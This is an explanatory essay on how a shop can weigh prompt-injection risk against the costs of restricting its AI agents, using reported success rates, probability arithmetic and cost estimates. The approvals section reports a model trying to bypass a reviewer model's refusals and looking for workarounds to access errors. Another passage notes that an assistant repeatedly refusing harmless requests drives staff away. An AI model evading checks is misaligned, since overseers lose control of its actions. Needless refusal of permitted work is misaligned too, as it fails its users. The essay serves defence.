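GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, so figures from different publications aren't directly comparable. A new model isn't always more resistant than its predecessor. Schneier quotes a 20.8% attack success rate within 15 tries for GPT-5.5, about the same as for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, and Astra, with safeguards on, did much better than Sol. The differences between developers are even larger. An owner who runs Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download, should expect a determined attacker to get through.

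A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though Anthropic ran that test in its own software.

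Current models do much worse on other tests. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. The results were published for Alice, a company with a commercial interest in AI safety, and a benchmark built from hard cases will produce high failure rates. But the same is true of Gray Swan's attacks, and it is unclear which set is closer to what a shop's inbox receives. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score near the maximum on the commonly used tests, so a near-perfect score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model can resist attacks.

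The first premise therefore still holds, but "sometimes" can now mean anything from a fraction of a percent to most attempts, depending on the model and the task. The ReLeak attacks also got past the filter in a widely used product.

### What a small success rate means over many tries

Suppose each hostile message succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent. All $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

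$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate per message | 5 hostile messages | 500 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 39.4% |

A public chat window might receive 500 hostile messages in a year, while an agent with a short list of senders might receive five. With the weaker model, the public agent is almost certain to fail at least once. A model that is ten times better reduces that risk to 39%, still eight times the risk of the weaker model behind the short list. When the risk of at least one failure is small, it is roughly $n \times p$, where $n$ is the number of hostile messages and $p$ is the chance that each one succeeds. With a model ten times better, the owner can therefore accept about ten times as many hostile messages at the same risk.

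Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. It would also predict a 38% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, compared with the 20.0% that Schneier quotes.

One reason is that many attacks are the same trick in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. Researchers retrained one copy of a small model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. These hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 tasks, and the other copy in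 up to 11. Both tools tended to reuse a trick once it worked, and their checks for variety measured only wording. Because thousands of successful attacks may use only a handful of techniques, an owner should ask a vendor how many different techniques it tested.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between scenarios. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others, its average success rate is 1%, and repeating it 500 times in each scenario doesn't raise that average. But the first message will succeed against an agent that matches the vulnerable scenario. Success also varies between attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that participants in a November 2026 contest broke a model in 2.8% of their attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some participants may have tried only a few times, and the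 contest may have covered more than prompt injection.

The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be better. The attacker can also rehearse on their own copy of the same product and send the shop only the version that worked. Five messages from such a person may be far more dangerous than 500 from people copying old tricks off the internet. A short list of senders still helps, because even a well-rehearsed message has to reach the agent to work.

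### Routes that remain through content

An attacker needs some route to the model but doesn't have to message the agent. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* warns that web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can carry hostile instructions even when the owner is the agent's only sender. SalesBleed and ReLeak both reached agents that outsiders could not message.

The benefit of a sender list therefore depends on where hostile text would come from. Suppose an agent receives five hostile messages a year by chat and 500 by email, each with a 0.1% chance of success. Closing the chat to outsiders lowers the chance of at least one success that year from 39.7% to 39.4%. Keeping outsiders' emails out of any session with powerful tools would instead lower it to 0.5%. The sender list was still worth having for the shop's original staff assistant because it had almost no drawbacks, but the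 manager would have been wrong to think it removed most of the risk.

### Hacked accounts and insiders

A list of allowed senders admits anyone who controls a listed account, including an attacker who has taken it over. If each of the 30 staff accounts had a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be about 26%. Requiring a second factor at login or shortening the list reduces that chance. An attacker who takes over an account also gains its rights and the trust of the owner's colleagues.

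An insider can misuse the agent without a prompt injection. A warehouse worker who wants to refund a friend can ask the agent to do it, and the request will get through because the worker is on the sender list. Only the refund function's check of the worker's permissions can stop the refund, though the record of who asked may deter some people.

This objection is a good reason to combine the list with limits on each account, but a weak reason to drop the list, because 30 accounts that might be hacked are still a smaller problem than every address in the world.

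### What users and owners pay

The shop loses business and information when it turns strangers away. If its mailbox accepted only addresses on file, it would miss enquiries from people who had not yet bought anything, and a regular customer writing from a new address would get no reply. Meta's own figures on recovered accounts suggest that automated help can matter a good deal to the people who use it.

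The manager can estimate whether closing the mailbox is worthwhile. Suppose 80 emails a week come from unknown addresses, and one in ten leads to an order that earns the shop £15. Blocking them costs £120 a week, or about £6,200 a year. If those addresses also send 500 hostile messages a year and 0.1% succeed, the shop should expect one success every two years. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent. With refunds capped at £500 a day, and assuming the shop notices within a day, the expected loss is £250 a year, so closing the mailbox would cost the shop far more than it saved.

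If one successful attack could instead expose every customer's record and cost £100,000, the expected loss would be up to £50,000, and closing the mailbox would look worthwhile. But it would be better to keep the mailbox open and remove the agent's access to those records.

Discarding whatever looks suspicious often makes an agent less useful, even when it stops attacks, but other defences can improve security without that loss. Help Net Security describes an experiment that tested PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than the researchers' own method, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because it had lost the data it needed. The researchers' method trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. After this training, their small model completed 64.95%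 of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. Attackers who rewrote their messages about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

Lists of senders also go out of date. A contractor who left in January may still be able to message the agent in March, while a buyer who started last week can't. The buyer's access gets fixed quickly because the buyer complains, but nobody complains about having too much access. If every contractor's entry has an expiry date, failing to update the list will lock out a current contractor, who will complain, instead of leaving a former one with access.

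Separate agents have to be updated separately. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and someone updates only the support agent, staff and customers will get different answers. Both agents can instead read the policy from one file that only staff may edit, while keeping their permissions separate.

Restrictions based on the audience make answers less informative. For example, the clerk can't get the shop's total wage bill. Privacy instructions are milder than hard limits, but they still made GPT-5.5's answers less helpful in the group-chat tests described earlier.

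Some staff will go around an assistant they find too limited. A worker who can't get a summary of delivery complaints may paste the tickets into a chatbot on a personal account, where the shop's limits don't apply and the shop has no record of what was shared. This could undo much of the restriction's benefit. If the assistant repeatedly refuses the same harmless request, the manager should treat that as a reason to change the rules and give the worker a safe way to do the task.

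### Approvals that nobody reads

Requiring approval lets an agent do the work while a person checks it, but a person can check only so much. Suppose a team leader at a shop receives 60 refund proposals a day and one in 1,000 is hostile. Reading them properly takes half an hour a day at 30 seconds each. A hostile proposal arrives about once every 17 working days, and on all the other days approving everything is correct. A busy person will eventually start approving proposals without reading them, and the shop will have a record of approval for a payment nobody examined.

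OpenAI measured how much it helps to tell a model when it must pause and ask the user. The tests used realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, told when to ask | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, told when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
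| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data leaked | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented many of the older model's mistakes but made little difference to the newer one overall. It still helped Astra with payments but did not reduce leaks. These results support asking people less often about routine work as models improve, while continuing to ask about payments. They don't measure whether real people read the requests.

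A second model can review some requests in place of a person. In OpenAI's coding tool, a reviewer model can block certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to bypass 5% of the reviewer's refusals, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or access error, Astra looked for a workaround in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. The tool has to enforce the decision, whether a person or a model makes it, because the agent may keep trying. Hostile text that fools the agent might also fool the reviewer model, so the reviewer shouldn't be the only check on a large payment.

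The shop can make human approval more reliable by asking for it less often. If the refund function pays small, ordinary refunds without approval, the team leader might see five unusual proposals a day instead of 60, each with the amount and the delivery record beside it. The manager could also occasionally add a fake proposal that the team leader should reject. If the team leader approves it, the manager learns that the check isn't working before an attacker finds out.

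### Three tasks compared

The same restriction can be essential for one task and useless for another.

| Task | Restricting senders | Limiting actions | Requiring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering public questions | Shuts out the people the agent is for | Works well: public information only, and no tools that change anything | Too slow, with little to protect |
| Changing account details | Essential: only the logged-in customer may ask | Essential: one account, and a fixed list of fields | Essential for contact details, through the contact already on file |
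| Summarising a shared inbox | Controls who asks, but not who wrote the emails | Works best: no tools, and output only to staff | Little use for the summary itself, but needed for large payments that follow from it |

Patel's *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails* sorts agents' authority into six levels: reading, recommending, drafting, carrying out low-risk actions, acting after approval or verification, and handing over to a person. These levels are more useful than just deciding whether an agent is "connected" to an order system, because looking up an order and cancelling it need different levels of authority.

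An agent that answers public questions for a shop needs only the first level. Someone may still trick it into giving a silly answer or promising a discount, so the shop should make clear that only the checkout sets prices. Requiring visitors to log in would add little protection if the agent can reach only what is already on the website.

Patel puts address changes at the fifth level. Customers are usually better approvers than staff, since they know whether they asked for the change and have a reason to read the message.

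For the shared inbox, the shop can let a model read everything and write a free-text summary, as long as only people read the summary. OpenClaw likewise recommends using a reader without tools for untrusted content. A hostile email could still distort the summary, for example by making the model omit a complaint, so staff should open the original before making a large payment. If someone pastes the summary into the staff assistant, the customer's text arrives under the employee's name, and the limits on the assistant's tools have to contain any harm it could cause.

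### When to loosen a restriction

An owner can reasonably loosen a restriction when the expected loss after the change is smaller than the benefit the restriction prevents. That loss falls if the model obeys hostile text less often, if fewer hostile messages arrive, or if the limit on possible damage is lower. The owner has the most direct control over the damage limit, so it makes sense to set it before opening the agent to more people.

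Evidence for loosening restrictions has to come from tests that match how the agent is used. Testing the same model in a coding environment proves little about an agent that clicks through web pages. The test should use the agent's own tools, let attackers adapt, and allow as many tries as the agent is likely to face. It should be repeated whenever the model is replaced, especially with a cheaper one. OpenClaw warns that smaller models are easier to hijack, and the results Schneier quotes are consistent with this. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, two less capable models in the same family.

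Better models are no reason to remove identity checks, because even a model that never obeyed a hostile email would have no way to verify who was typing. Meta's support assistant sent reset links to the wrong people without any prompt injection. Comparing two addresses also takes almost no computation, so removing the check would gain little.

The shop could start by restoring the warehouse worker's access to the summary of delivery complaints. A separate session would read the original tickets, with no refund tool and no access to other files, and show its answer only to the worker. If that goes well for a few months, the manager could let the refund function pay up to £75 without approval, instead of £50, and lower the limit again if losses grow by more than the saved staff time is worth.
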